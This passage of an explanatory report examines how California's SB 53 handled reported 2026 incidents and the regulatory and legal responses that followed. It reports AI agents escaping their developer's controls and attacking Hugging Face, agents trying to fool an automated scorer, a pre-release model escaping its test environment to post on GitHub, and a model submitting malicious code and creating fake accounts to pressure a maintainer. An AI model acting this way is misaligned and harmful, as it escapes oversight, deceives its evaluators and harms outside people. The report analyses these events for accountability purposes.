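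Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings on falsified records, so the strongest evidence of deception was not yet public. That evidence might not have changed his answer, because the agents in the transcripts were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI reported little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. But a law on catastrophic AI risk should not leave so much doubt about agents that escaped their developer's controls and attacked another company.

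The law also requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Hugging Face could have used this route, but the same narrow definitions would have applied.

Even with a broader definition, Californians might not have learned about the attack any sooner. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company's announcement. The state would also have kept the report confidential.

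The June alert and the July outage are a better argument for changing the law. Both were near misses, because agents had escaped OpenAI's controls but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline starting on 27 June would have expired on 12 July, during the intrusion, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June. A report might not have enabled officials to stop the next attack, but a duty to report near misses would have made somebody at OpenAI decide whether the alert was serious, and that person might have asked what other teams had seen.

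State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that he considered the choice of the narrower law a mistake. SB 53's incident definitions were narrowed before it passed, which supports part of his complaint.

In August, OpenAI also called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had earlier opposed the law, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack may have changed minds at the company. OpenAI also had less to lose from tougher rules once it had disclosed its own incident, and the rules would bind its competitors too.

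### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and The Next Web reports that these did not trigger California's law either. The timing suggests that the two companies searched their records after hearing about OpenAI's incident or already knew of incidents they had not made public. Once one company has admitted such a failure, its rivals risk less by admitting their own, and they may look worse if someone else reveals them later.

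OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In another case that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because the institute ran the test, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to find out what had happened.

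### Official demands for information

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew its source. In early August, Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, because no employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Regulators can demand documents without proving a crime, and several have since demanded them or prepared to do so.

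The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It was using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a law on AI. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

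By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, starting as soon as that month. The Commission may face a legal obstacle, because some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, European law may not cover dangerous models while developers are still testing them, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

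California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the state could demand the internal messages from May, June and early July that METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate. Lawyers learned what DuPont knew about PFOA through discovery, though the public had to wait years for many of those documents.
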